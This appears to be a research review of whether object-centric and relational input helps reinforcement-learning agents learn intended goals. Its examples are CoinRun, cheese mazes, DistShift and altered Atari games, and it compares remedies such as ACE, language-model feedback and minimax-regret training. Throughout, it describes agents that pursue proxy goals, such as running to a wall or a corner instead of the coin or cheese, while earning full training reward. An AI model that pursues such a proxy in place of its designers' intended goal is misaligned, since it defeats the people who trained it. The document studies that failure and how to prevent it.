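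The main example is a taxi that has to pick up a passenger on a grid and drop them off elsewhere. The environment is described with four object classes (taxi, passenger, destination and wall) and five relations. For example, touch_N(taxi, wall) is true if a wall lies directly north of the taxi, and on(taxi, passenger) is true if both are in the same cell. The agent has to learn rules that connect conditions to effects, such as "if no wall touches the taxi to the north, the action North raises the taxi's y-coordinate by 1".

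The algorithm learns the rules by comparing cases. Suppose the taxi moves one cell east from a spot with a wall to its west, and later does the same from a spot without one. With each relation written as 1 if true and 0 if false, the condition is 1001001 for the first move and 1000001 for the second. The algorithm keeps the values they share, giving 100\*001, where the asterisk marks the western wall as irrelevant to moving east. Because the rules refer to classes of objects, they apply to every wall, including those the taxi has not yet encountered.

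Diuk and colleagues compared this algorithm with one that received coordinates and two helpful yes-or-no features but no relations. On a 5-by-5 grid, the object-based algorithm needed 529 steps to learn the best policy for six test situations, while the other needed 1,676. On a 10-by-10 grid, which had over 14 times as many states, they needed 821 and 19,866 steps. The object-based agent had little to relearn because walls work the same way everywhere.

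This is strong evidence that relations help an agent learn how its world works. Marom and Rosman (2018) report a similar kind of transfer in *Zero-Shot Transfer with Deictic Object-Oriented Representation in Reinforcement Learning*. They found that the earlier framework could learn only some classes of tasks efficiently, and designed one that covers more classes and carries its knowledge of the dynamics to new tasks without further training. In both cases, the agent transfers knowledge of what actions do, but it could have all of that knowledge and still head for the wrong object.

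### Relations learned from data

Instead of writing the relations down, a designer can include a component that compares objects and let training determine what it compares. Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018) did this in *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* with self-attention, which computes

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V.

Each of the N objects has one row in each of the matrices Q, K and V, which the network obtains from the object's vector through learned maps. The row in Q is the object's query, or what it is looking for, so to speak. The row in K is its key, against which the other objects' queries are matched, and the row in V is the information it passes on. Multiplying Q by the transpose of K gives an N-by-N table with a score for every pair of objects. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a key, keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. The softmax turns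 each row of the table into positive weights that add up to 1. Row i of the result A is then

aᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ,

a mixture of what all the objects pass on, weighted by their relevance to object i. In Pong, the row for the agent's paddle might give most of its weight to the ball. The network runs several such computations in parallel, called heads, and each can learn a different relation. It can also stack them to capture relations among more than two objects.

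Zambaldi and colleagues took the grid of feature vectors output by a convolutional network, added x and y coordinates to each vector, and treated every cell as an entity, although a cell is not really an object. Their agent therefore has a relational prior but hardly an object-centric one. Delfosse and colleagues fed OCAtari's 12 numbers into an ordinary fully connected network, which has to learn any relations itself, so the prior in their agent is object-centric and hardly relational.

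Box-World tests agents in a room of 12 by 12 pixels with locked boxes. Each box contains a key to another box or, in one case, a gem, and opening a wrong box can make the gem unreachable. Agents with attention solved over 98% of the training levels, while agents with extra convolutional layers instead solved less than 75%. In one attention head, most of each key's attention weight was on the locks it could open. Both kinds of agent had trained on solutions of up to four boxes. On levels that required six, eight or ten, agents with attention still solved more than 88%, while those without it solved 5% with six boxes and none with eight or ten. On levels that required a pairing of key and lock that had appeared only on wrong paths in training, agents with attention solved 97% and those without it solved 13%.

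These differences are large, but they concern skill. Keys and boxes were placed at random, so going to a fixed position could not serve as a proxy for reaching the gem, and the researchers did not examine which goal the failing agents had learned.

Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) describe a more general design in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*. A graph network represents objects as nodes and relations as edges between them, and adds a vector u for properties of the whole scene. One pass consists of three updates:

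e′ₖ = φᵉ(eₖ, v_r, v_s, u)

v′ᵢ = φᵛ(ē′ᵢ, vᵢ, u)

u′ = φᵘ(ē′, v̄′, u)

The first function computes a new vector for edge k from its old vector, eₖ, and the vectors of the two nodes it connects, the receiver v_r and the sender v_s. The second updates each node i using ē′ᵢ, a summary of all the edges that point to it, such as their sum. The third updates the scene vector from summaries of all edges and all nodes. The functions φ are usually trained neural networks. The designer, or a separate program, supplies the nodes and edges. Two objects with no edge between them cannot influence each other directly. Self-attention corresponds to a graph with an edge between every pair of nodes and a weighted sum as the summary.

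The framework assumes that the objects have already been identified. Battaglia and colleagues wrote in 2018 that no single method could reliably extract them from raw images, and Atari games were still difficult for learned methods five years later. On seven games, two object-discovery networks reached average detection scores of 31.5% and 77.3%, compared with 93.9% for OCAtari's method of reading objects from the game's memory. The comparison somewhat favours the memory-based method, because people had worked out its rules separately for each game.

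### What the symmetries guarantee

A symmetry is a change to the input that leaves the output the same or alters it in a predictable way. Building a symmetry into a network guarantees generalization only across that kind of change, because the network's output must then stay the same or change in the predictable way.

| Built-in property | How designers obtain it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference to order | A sum, mean, maximum or attention over the set of objects | The agent acts the same however the list is arranged |
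| Shared functions | One function for all objects, or for all pairs | Two objects with identical attributes and relations get identical treatment |
| Indifference to place | Only differences between coordinates in the input | The agent acts the same if the whole scene shifts |
| Any number of objects | A summary that accepts sets of any size | The network can process larger scenes, though not necessarily well |

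Ignoring the order in which objects are listed saves the most training. Five objects can be listed in 120 orders, and in the worst case a fully connected network could have to learn each one separately. Let X be a matrix with one object per row and P a matrix that rearranges the rows. Self-attention without position labels satisfies f(PX) = P f(X), so rearranging the objects only rearranges the results. If the network then takes the maximum or the sum over all objects, its output no longer depends on their order.

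Locatello and colleagues prove that, in slot attention, reordering the image features has no effect and reordering the initial slots only reorders the final ones. The slots start at random, so the ball may be in slot 2 one time and slot 5 the next. A policy that reads slots in a fixed order would have trouble with this variation, so designers usually put attention between the slots and the policy.

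None of these properties concerns whether an agent pursues a coin or a wall. The two have different attributes, so a network that ignores the order of its list of entities can still treat them quite differently. Attention also doesn't remove absolute position if every entity includes its x and y coordinates, as in Box-World. The rule "go to the object furthest to the right" gives the same result whatever order the objects are listed in.

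### The case for expecting better goals

The hypothesis is that an agent which receives the coin as a separate object is more likely to pursue the coin. Part of the reasoning comes from Battaglia and colleagues, who argue that a bias towards objects and relations should favour solutions that carry over to new combinations of familiar parts, though a badly matched bias can make performance worse. Their successful examples mostly involve predicting physical systems and solving larger problems, so applying the argument to goals requires a further inference.

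Delfosse and colleagues cite the CoinRun experiments and write that object-centric agents help people understand an agent's reasoning, detect misalignment and possibly correct it. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* makes a similar case using Pong. But this argument is mainly about inspection. A person who can read the agent's concepts may notice that it relies on the wrong one and remove that concept, even if the agent was no likelier to learn the right goal in the first place.

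A more direct argument draws on Hermann and colleagues' finding that the features of larger objects tend to be more available. A coin covers only a small part of a CoinRun image, but in a list of objects its position takes up two numbers, the same as a monster's, so the coin should become easier for the agent to use. That seems plausible to me, but "keep moving right" needs no information about the coin, and listing the coin doesn't make that policy harder to learn.

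In many earlier papers, researchers had expected object-centric input to improve generalization, reasoning and learning speed in reinforcement learning. When Yoon, Wu and colleagues (2023) reviewed the evidence in *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, they knew of no study that had systematically demonstrated these benefits. In their own experiments, slots helped mainly when the agent had to compare objects, for instance to find the odd one out. When the agent only had to reach a known target and avoid other objects, which is closer to the coin task, most of the agents without slots also succeeded over 80% of the time.

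## When structure can separate two goals that earn the same reward

An object-centric or relational prior can influence which of two goals an agent learns when both earn the same reward in training. It leaves the rewards equal but changes which policies the network can compute from its input and how easily training finds them.

A goal is expressible if the network can compute, from the input it receives, a policy that pursues the goal both in training and after the distribution shift. It is not expressible if two situations call for different actions under that goal but produce the same input. For a given pair of goals, a prior can have one of four effects:

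- It makes the proxy goal inexpressible. An agent whose input contains no trace of the wall cannot steer by the wall, so if it earns the reward, it must be doing so in some other way.
- It makes the proxy goal harder to learn than the intended one. The agent could still learn either, but training tends to produce the intended goal.
- It leaves both goals equally easy. The outcome then depends on things like the random seed and earlier training.
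- It makes the intended goal inexpressible. More training on the same input cannot fix this.

A prior reduces goal misgeneralization only if it rules out the proxy or makes it harder to learn. A prior can also increase the risk by making the intended goal harder to learn than the proxy. It can also rule out one proxy but not another, as a prior that treats the wall in CoinRun as background would.

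### A coin and a wall on a line

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers, not an experimental result. An agent moves left or right along a line. Its input consists of the signed distance to the coin, d_c, and the signed distance to the end wall, d_w, which are positive for things on its right. It moves right if

w₁·d_c + w₂·d_w

is positive and left if it is negative. To keep the arithmetic simple, training fits this sum to the signed distance to the place where the agent gets its reward.

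In every training level the coin lies at the wall, so both distances have the same value d. The fit requires (w₁ + w₂)·d = d, which determines only that w₁ + w₂ = 1. An agent with weights of 1 and 0 seeks only the coin, and an agent with weights of 0 and 1 seeks only the wall, but they behave identically throughout training.

If the agent is now at position 4, the coin at 2 and the wall at 10, the signed distance is −2 to the coin and +6 to the wall. Since the weights add up to 1, the weighted sum is 6 − 8w₁, and the agent turns back for the coin only if w₁ is greater than 0.75.

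Among all the weights that fit the training levels, gradient descent from zero finds the pair with the smallest norm (the smallest w₁² + w₂²), which is 0.5 and 0.5. The sum is then −1 + 3 = +2, so the agent moves right, away from the coin. The wall affects the sum more than the coin does, even though the weights are equal, because the wall is further away.

Suppose the designer now measures the distance to the wall in units half as long, which doubles its value in the input. The fit requires w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, and the smallest-norm solution is w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.4. Because the wall's input is twice as large, its effective share is 0.8, and the sum rises to −0.4 + 4.8 = +4.4. In general, multiplying the wall's distance by k gives the coin a share of 1/(1 + k²) and the wall the rest. Listing the wall's distance twice has a similar but weaker effect, since each of the three inputs then gets a third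 of the weight.

| Input to the agent | Share of coin | Share of wall | Sum in the test | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both distances, same scale | 0.5 | 0.5 | +2 | Away from the coin |
| Wall distance doubled | 0.2 | 0.8 | +4.4 | Away from the coin |
| Coin distance doubled | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.4 | Towards the coin |
| Wall removed | 1 | none | −2 | Towards the coin |
| Coin removed | none | 1 | +6 | Away from the coin |

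Removing the wall makes the proxy impossible to express, and removing the coin does the same to the intended goal. Doubling the coin's distance makes the proxy harder to learn, but only just enough to turn the agent around. All the agents in the table would earn the maximum reward in training.

A single training level with the coin away from the wall would separate the two goals without any of these changes. If the agent starts at 0, with the coin at 3 and the wall at 9, the fit also requires 3w₁ + 9w₂ = 3. Together with w₁ + w₂ = 1, this leaves only w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. Any level in which the two distances differ gives the same weights.

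Real agents, such as those in the corner maze of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, needed more than one such level, and the example suggests one reason. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the sum in the new level is 6 instead of 3, a squared error of 9. If one level in 100 is of this kind, the average squared error is only 0.09, whereas an untrained agent nine steps from the coin starts with a squared error of 81. Training that stops a little early may therefore leave the weights uncorrected.

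### Why gradient descent splits the weight

The smallest-norm rule is a known property of gradient descent on linear problems with more unknowns than data. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, explain that gradient descent reaches the zero-error solution closest to its starting point. This happens because every update is a combination of the training inputs, so the weights can only move in directions that occur in the data. In the coin example, the two inputs are always equal, so each update changes both weights by the same amount.

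The starting weights matter for the same reason. If the coin's weight starts at 0.6 and the wall's at 0, both rise by 0.2, to 0.8 and 0.2, and the agent goes back for the coin. If the starting weights are swapped, it goes to the wall. This may partly explain why some of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents preferred opposite objects although they differed only in their seed.

According to Gunasekar and colleagues, step size and the choice of examples for each update do not change the solution in this linear setting, but some other training algorithms do. An appendix to *Robust Recovery via Implicit Bias of Discrepant Learning Rates for Double Over-parameterization* (2020) shows that when weights have separate learning rates, training finds the solution with the smallest weighted norm instead of the smallest norm. If the wall's weight learns four times as fast as the coin's, the result is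 again 0.2 and 0.8, the same as if the designer had doubled the wall's distance.

This would be of limited interest if it applied only to straight-line fits. But the method that Brown and Young used to predict the choices of real reinforcement-learning agents follows nearly the same geometry. If its simulated training runs until the latent variables stop changing, in a maze without distractors, they go from their old values w_old to

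w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − φ·Sw_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] · Sᵀφ.

The variables take the shortest path to a point where the training goal has the value 1/τ. If the saliency matrix S is the identity matrix, τ is 1 and the goal has two features, both weights change equally, as in the coin example. S has the same role as the scale k, since a more salient feature gets more of the value. The method's predictions were fairly accurate, which suggests that trained agents divide value among tied features in roughly this way. However, those features were colours and shapes, not an object and a position.

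### Gradient starvation

In practice, two features may agree in most training examples but not all. The data then contain some evidence for the intended goal, but a network can fail to learn from it. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for one such failure, in which the most frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, give a general account for classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. Once a network classifies an example correctly by one feature, that example contributes little to further updates, and the other features in it receive hardly any training signal. Let z_j be the trained network's response to feature j, and let s_i be the strength of feature i. Feature i starves feature j if

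dz_j / d(s_i²) < 0,

that is, if strengthening one feature weakens the response to the other. They prove that the stronger of two coupled features starves the weaker one, under the assumptions that there are two classes and that the network is wide enough to behave like a linear function of its parameters. The coin example has a similar property, because the coin's share, 1/(1 + k²), falls as k rises.

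In one experiment, they trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, so that the horizontal coordinate was just sufficient to separate the groups. This small change was enough to make the network ignore the vertical coordinate. Longer training, dropout, a different optimizer and a different architecture made no difference.

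Networks can even rely on an easily learned feature over a more reliable one. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, gave networks an easy feature that predicted the label 80% of the time and a difficult one that did so 90% of the time, and the networks relied on the easy one. A prior that makes the coin hard to extract could therefore lead an agent to pursue the wall instead, even if some training levels separate the two.

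Pezeshki and colleagues also propose a remedy that penalises large outputs instead of large weights. They tested it on handwritten digits whose colour usually matched the label in training and usually contradicted it in the test. Test accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%, although they tuned all the methods with access to the test conditions. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) finds that the preference for shortcuts can persist under this penalty. The penalty also could not help with a perfect tie. In the coin example, every pair of weights that adds up to 1 produces the same outputs in training and so receives the same penalty.

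Changing the input, however, can shift which feature a network relies on without changing the labels. Hermann and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures of birds whose backgrounds often matched the type of bird. When they enlarged the birds, removed patches of the background or took away its colour, the networks became better at classifying birds on mismatched backgrounds. This is the closest evidence here that making a proxy harder to use can reduce a network's reliance on it, but it comes from classifiers, not reinforcement-learning agents.

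Their artificial data suggest that a designer can do this by changing a feature's scale, as in the coin example, or its nesting, which is the number of layers of computation between the feature and the raw input. Networks relied more on the shortcut when the intended feature was more deeply nested. By the same logic, an input that gives the distance to the coin directly, but requires the network to work out where the level ends, should lead the network to rely more on the coin.

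### What the linear example leaves out

The agent with equal weights moves right from position 4 but stops at 6, halfway between the coin and the wall, where the two terms cancel. The CoinRun agents of Langosco and colleagues went all the way to the wall and sometimes through it. A neural network can combine its inputs in ways that a weighted sum cannot, for instance to make the agent head for whichever object is further to the right.

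*How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) treats the smallest-norm rule as exact for linear regression but only approximate for networks with ReLU units, which are among the most common building blocks. The effect of scale differs too. In the experiments of Hermann and colleagues, linear networks hardly favoured the more available feature. This doesn't contradict the coin example, which has no data in which the two features vary independently. In the experiments they partly did, so the data determined both weights, and a linear fit can offset a larger input with a smaller weight.

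We usually can't tell in advance which of two goals a deep network will find easier to learn. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about what makes a feature simple. Some suggest low frequency, others how well a linear readout can recover the feature before training, and others the length of the shortest program that computes it. Designers will mostly have to train agents to find out whether a prior makes the proxy harder to learn.

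The most serious omission is the constant term. Nearly every network can prefer an action regardless of its input. Suppose the designer removes the wall from the example, adds a constant input of 1 with weight w₀, and trains the agent on the correct direction, +1 for right, instead of the distance. The fit then requires

w₀ + w₁·d_c = 1

at every distance that occurs in training. The only solution is w₀ = 1 and w₁ = 0, so the agent always moves right and takes no notice of the coin, although the coin is the only object left in its input. This is the "move right" proxy that described Langosco and colleagues' policy best. A network with a built-in mirror symmetry, in which reversing the scene must reverse the action, could not learn it. The original example has that symmetry because it has no constant, and this is why removing the wall was enough there.

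### The upper-right corner of a maze

In the maze where the cheese always lay in the upper right corner, the proxy goal was a position. An encoding without positions would seem to rule it out. For example, the agent's input could contain only the offset from the mouse to the cheese. This encoding is shift-invariant, because the offset stays the same if both shift together.

In one 10-by-10 maze, the mouse is halfway up the right-hand edge, the cheese is three squares to its left, and the upper right corner is straight up. In another, the mouse is halfway along the top edge, the cheese is again three squares to its left, and the corner is to the right. The input is the same in both mazes, so a policy without memory must respond in the same way and cannot head for the corner in both. It therefore cannot represent "go to the upper right corner", but it can represent "go to the cheese", which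 needs only the cheese's offset from the mouse. It could still have a general preference for moving up and right, as in the coin example. An agent with memory could work out where it is by bumping into the edges.

However, this mouse also cannot see the maze walls, so it would get stuck on the way to the cheese. If the designer adds the walls as objects, with positions relative to the mouse, the mouse can again represent the corner, as the place where the topmost walls meet the rightmost ones. This description still works if the whole maze shifts, so shift invariance does not exclude it.

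The corner may still be harder to learn than the cheese, since the input includes the cheese's offset but the network has to compute the corner's from many walls. However, a network that takes the maximum over all objects already has the operation needed to find the outermost walls. Experiments are needed to determine whether the prior helps in this case.

Object structure that keeps absolute positions should help even less. In experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the mice received a 15-by-15 grid of binary values in several channels instead of coloured pixels, and they still went to the corner when levels with the cheese elsewhere were rare.

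Keys and chests presents a similar difficulty, because removing the keys from the input would rule out the proxy but also leave the agent unable to look for the keys it needs. When the intended goal depends on the same objects as the proxy, a prior can at best make the proxy harder to learn.

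## What has been tested in coin, maze and grid tasks

The most direct experiment would repeat the moved-coin test of Langosco and colleagues with an agent that receives a list of objects instead of pixels. Searches in late 2026 found no such experiment, and no tests of agents with slots, object lists or relational attention on the moved-cheese or keys-and-chests tasks. The searches only partly covered work from 2025 and 2026, so they may have missed recent experiments.

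*Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) came close to testing goal misgeneralization. It trained an agent with a structured model of its environment on 500 CoinRun levels and then moved it to harder ones, where the model captured newly appearing enemies that the competing methods missed. But the study used the game settings from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, which place the coin at the far right, so its scores cannot distinguish an agent that seeks the coin from one that only moves right.

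A direct test would also need a control, such as the invisible coin used by Shah and colleagues, because a higher score could come from better survival alone.

### A decision tree that followed the wall

The closest test with structured input used a small grid world. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) trained agents whose policy is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. Both the method, called SYMPOL, and the experiment first appeared in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024). SYMPOL uses PPO, as the CoinRun experiments did, but trains a tree instead of a neural network as the policy. The critic is still a neural network because only the policy needs to be readable.

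The task, DistShift, is a room with a goal square and lava that the agent must avoid. In training, the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava is always in the same place. The agent sees a three-by-three patch of squares. Every test in the tree checks for one kind of object on one of these squares, such as lava directly ahead. The input therefore consists of named objects, including the goal, at positions relative to the agent.

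On the unchanged level, the trees earned an average reward of 0.939 over 25 episodes, close to the 0.951 of an ordinary neural network. Marton inspected a tree before testing it elsewhere. It had learned to keep an empty square on its left, which in this room means following the wall, and not to step into lava. It had not learned how to get around lava, and neither rule involves the goal. Marton therefore concluded that the agent had not learned the intended task, although it solved the training level every time.

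The test levels had the goal and the lava in different places. In one published run, the agent follows the wall until it reaches the lava and gets stuck. In another, it walks past the goal when the goal is directly to its left, and also gets stuck at the lava. A plausible reason is that the tree checks for empty squares, and a square that contains the goal isn't empty.

These runs fit a lost shortcut better than goal misgeneralization, which is how Marton presents them. In both, the agent applies a fixed rule to the squares around it until the rule stops working, much like the lost walker in Langosco and colleagues' grid. It doesn't skilfully reach some other target, such as the top right corner. One could reply that following the wall was the proxy goal and that the agent pursued it competently as far as the lava. The run past the goal partly supports this reading, since the agent ignored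 a goal it could see. A clearer test would move only the goal and keep the lava in its training position. If the agent still walked to the top right corner, that would be goal misgeneralization in the same sense as in CoinRun. The published evidence consists of example runs, without success rates for the changed levels.

The small field of view also makes the result harder to interpret. When the goal is outside the patch, its position doesn't affect the input, so a tree without memory can't head for the goal until it comes into view. Until then the agent needs some rule for moving around, and following the wall worked well in training.

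Marton next trained the agent on levels with random goal and lava positions, and the new tree solved the randomized examples. If the goal is on the square to the left or right, the agent turns towards it. Otherwise, if there is a wall two squares ahead, the agent usually moves forward if the goal is directly or diagonally in front and turns left if it isn't. If there is no wall two squares ahead, it turns right at lava and otherwise moves forward. The agent still can't seek a distant goal, but unlike with the old tree, it responds to a nearby one.

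The change in the policy came from the varied training. The input had already contained the goal, and according to Marton, policies that people cannot read failed in the same way as the tree. Object structure did let people see the problem before the agent failed, and it made clear what to vary.

Reading a decision tree is useful only if the agent uses that tree as its policy. A common alternative to training the tree directly, as SYMPOL does, is to train a neural network and then fit a tree to its behaviour. On five control tasks, such as balancing a pole, rewards fell by an average of 2.5 to 3.4 standard deviations when a fitted tree replaced the network, while SYMPOL's rewards barely changed. On the original DistShift level, however, the fitted trees earned 0.952 and 0.954, slightly more than SYMPOL. They might still differ from the network on changed levels, which were not used to fit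 them.

### Two candidate rewards in CoinRun

The other remedies in these tasks supply the missing information without using object structure, which makes them useful for comparison.

Armstrong and colleagues used ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), which keeps more than one interpretation of the training reward. ACE is proprietary and the paper doesn't publish its algorithm, but it belongs to a family of methods that look for several explanations of the same data. They describe one such method, DivDis, which gives a network several outputs. All the outputs must fit the labelled examples, but a penalty discourages them from agreeing on additional unlabelled examples. In CoinRun, "coin reached" and "right-hand end reached" both fit the training rewards, but they can disagree in levels where the coin has been moved.

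The procedure has four steps:

1. The agent trains on ordinary levels and collects examples of situations with and without a reward. Each example contains the last two images, so that movement is visible, and a grey bar that encodes the action.
2. It explores 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly to the right, and saves the images from the first 50 time steps. It receives no reward there.
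3. ACE compares the new images with the old examples and produces two candidate reward functions. One turns out to reward reaching the right-hand end, the other reaching the coin.
4. A person looks at one typical high-scoring image for each candidate and picks the right one. The agent then trains for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

In a variant without the human choice, the "prudent" agent maximises the average of the two candidates. Armstrong and colleagues tested the agents on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins.

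| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Lead over the crude policy |
|---|---|---|
| Crude policy that only moves or jumps right | 55.50% | none |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE agent with one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The full ACE agent's lead over the crude policy is more than four times the standard agent's. Survival skills could explain part of this, since the ACE agent had extra practice on the test levels. No agent practised for the same 100,000 steps with the "go right" reward, which would have isolated the effect of the goal. Armstrong and colleagues also don't divide the remaining 28.3% of levels into deaths and missed coins. The agent's behaviour also changed, however. In the level where the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall, the ACE agent goes back for the coin. In another, the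 standard agent stays on the left, away from some monsters, while the ACE agent jumps straight to the coin. These few examples are better evidence of a new goal than the percentages.

The prudent agent achieved its result without being told which candidate was right. Averaging is less promising when an agent can satisfy only one candidate. In the maze with a yellow gem and a red line, for example, an agent that values both candidates equally would have no reason to prefer the line, even if the designers wanted it to collect lines.

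### A language model's preferences in the maze

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, obtained the missing information from a language model. They used the maze in which the cheese is in the upper right corner during training, and varied the size of the region where it could appear from 1 (a fixed position) to 10. They trained one agent with the normal reward for 75 million steps. They trained another the same way for two thirds of that time, then paused.

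They first gave GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, examples of the agent's runs and asked how its behaviour might fail elsewhere. In 80% of queries, the model pointed out that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable in training. Following its suggestion, the researchers collected 158 runs in mazes with the cheese in random places. They formed 1,800 pairs of runs from mazes of equal size and asked GPT-4 which run in each pair was better. The model chose the run shown second 56% of the time and the run shown first 43% of the time, so they asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the answers.

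The next step was to turn these preferences into a reward. A network R assigns a number to every move, and R(ω) is the sum of these numbers over a run ω. The predicted probability that GPT-4 prefers run 1 to run 2 is

P(1 over 2) = exp R(ω₁) / (exp R(ω₁) + exp R(ω₂)).

Training adjusts R to make these predictions match the preferences as closely as possible. The agent then returned to its original training mazes for the remaining steps, with the learned reward in place of the normal one.

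Agents trained this way earned more than agents with the normal reward in mazes with randomly placed cheese when the training region had size 2 to 7 or 9. They gained the most at size 4 and did about as well as the normal agents at the other three sizes. They all still earned the maximum reward in the training mazes. An equal mix of the two rewards brought no improvement for regions smaller than 4. The study seems to have trained one agent per setting, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance.

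At size 1 the method did not help, because the agent used the learned reward only in mazes where the cheese was in the corner. That reward came from mazes with moved cheese, but even a reward that distinguishes cheese from corners can't change the agent's preference between them if the agent never encounters them apart. ACE avoids this problem because its agent continues training on levels with moved coins.

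GPT-4 solved only 10% of 50 mazes, all of which took three moves or fewer. It could, however, tell whether a given run had reached the cheese in 77% of 100 cases, where guessing would be right half the time. Nait El Barj and Sautory take this as evidence that a model can supervise a task it can't perform. But GPT-4's task was easier because it was given object structure and the intended goal, whereas the agent still saw pixels. GPT-4 received each maze as a text map in which 1 stood for a wall, 0 for an open square, 2 for the start and 10 for the cheese, along with an explanation that the mouse should reach the cheese.

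Nait El Barj and Sautory observe that their agents learned a location rather than a feature of the cheese, whichever reward they used. They suggest that a location may be simpler to learn, that the cheese may not be salient enough, or that the input may give clearer cues about position. An object list would address low salience, but a location might still be simpler to learn or have clearer cues.

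### Searching for levels where the proxy fails

Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the normal reward and changed how training chooses its levels. Their method relies on regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible return in a level:

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ), with the maximum taken over all policies π′.

Minimax-regret training looks for the policy with the smallest regret when an adversary, usually another program, picks the worst levels for that policy. If a mouse always goes to the corner and has a regret of 1 in the 1% of levels where the cheese is elsewhere, its average regret is 0.01. If an adversary picks only those levels, the average rises to 1.

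If the agent can observe the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level and so has zero regret everywhere. Any policy within ε of the minimax optimum therefore has a regret of at most ε under every mix of levels, including the mix it encounters after training. Such a policy can't ignore the cheese in most of those levels if doing so would add more than ε to its regret. This guarantee doesn't depend on the network's biases, but it assumes that training gets within ε of the optimum and that the adversary can reach every relevant level.

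Real methods only approximate the adversary. Robust prioritized level replay draws levels from the training distribution, estimates the agent's regret in each and keeps those with the highest estimates for training. ACCEL also makes small random changes to the levels it has kept. When its regret estimates used the exact best possible return, ACCEL avoided goal misgeneralization in all three grid tasks at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001%, which is far below the share ordinary training needed.

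Calculating regret exactly requires a program that solves each level. Without one, the researchers used the highest return the agent had ever achieved in a level as an estimate of the best possible. In the keys-and-chests task, ACCEL with these estimates did worse than ordinary training. If the agent has never opened more than one of three chests and now opens one again, its estimated regret is zero, although it could have opened two more. The search then passes over a level from which the agent could learn a lot.

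Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, identify another problem: learning can stall when some regret is impossible to remove, for instance because the agent can't see something it needs. Once the agent has reached the lowest possible worst-case regret, the adversary keeps choosing levels where the agent can't improve, even if it could still improve on others. They propose a refined objective and an algorithm, ReMiDi, that lets the agent keep learning in such cases.

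That limitation matters if designers combine minimax regret with a reduced object list. A mouse that receives only the offset to the cheese can't plan around walls, so mazes with long detours would always produce high regret. The adversary might keep selecting those mazes instead of ones that distinguish the cheese from the corner.

### What each remedy needs

All these remedies add information missing from the original training levels, but they get it from different sources. They were scored on different tasks with different measures, so the table compares what they require rather than how well they work.

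| Remedy | Levels where the goals come apart | Other information | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some randomly placed coins in training | Yes, with the true reward | Designers must know what to vary | Far fewer missed coins in CoinRun |
| Minimax-regret training | Yes, with the true reward, though they can be very rare | An estimate of the best possible return | Works with much rarer distinguishing levels, but failed with poor estimates |
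| ACE | Yes, without rewards | One human choice, or none for the prudent agent | 71.70% or 65.42% of coins, against 59.13% |
| Language-model feedback | Yes, without rewards, to collect the runs | A stated goal, marked maps and preferences between runs | Gains for seven of ten region sizes, none for a fixed position |
| Object list | No | A person's choice of objects and attributes | No direct test found; a tree on DistShift walked past the goal |

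Rewards in varied training levels give the most information about the intended goal, because each run to the wall that earns no reward is evidence against the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that this requires a reward function that stays correct in rare situations, which designers may not have checked. ACE and language-model feedback do not need such rewards, but someone must be able to run the agent in changed levels before relying on it. This is easy for a video game but may be harder for a robot whose designers do not know what will change.

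An object list is the only remedy in the table that designers could use without any such levels. But including the intended goal among the objects gives the agent no reason to pursue it, as the first DistShift tree illustrates. Designers could see from the tree that the shortcut depends on the wall and try to remove the wall from the list. In DistShift, though, the agent also needs to see the walls to navigate the room.

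## Object-based agents on altered Atari games

The DistShift result covers one kind of agent, a decision tree, in one small room. Atari games allow a broader test because researchers have altered dozens of them and run many kinds of trained agents on the altered versions. The results are mostly scores, which are better for measuring how much skill an agent keeps after a change than for identifying its goal.

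### Changing a game through its memory

*HackAtari* (2024) introduced software for altering Atari games, with 50 variations on 16 games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) extended it to more than 200 variations and tested pixel agents, object-based agents and people on some of them.

The games' source code isn't public, so HackAtari overwrites values in the console's memory while a game runs. In Pong, for example, one memory cell holds the ball's horizontal speed. While this value shows that the ball is moving towards the agent, HackAtari keeps resetting the opponent's vertical position to its previous value, so the opponent stands still. The ball and the agent's paddle work as before. This variation, Lazy Enemy, exposes agents that have learned to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

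Most of the variations make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. Earlier researchers often tested agents on harder versions, where a lower score might only reflect the added difficulty. That explanation is much less plausible if an agent that has learned to cross a busy road scores worse when all the cars are stationary.

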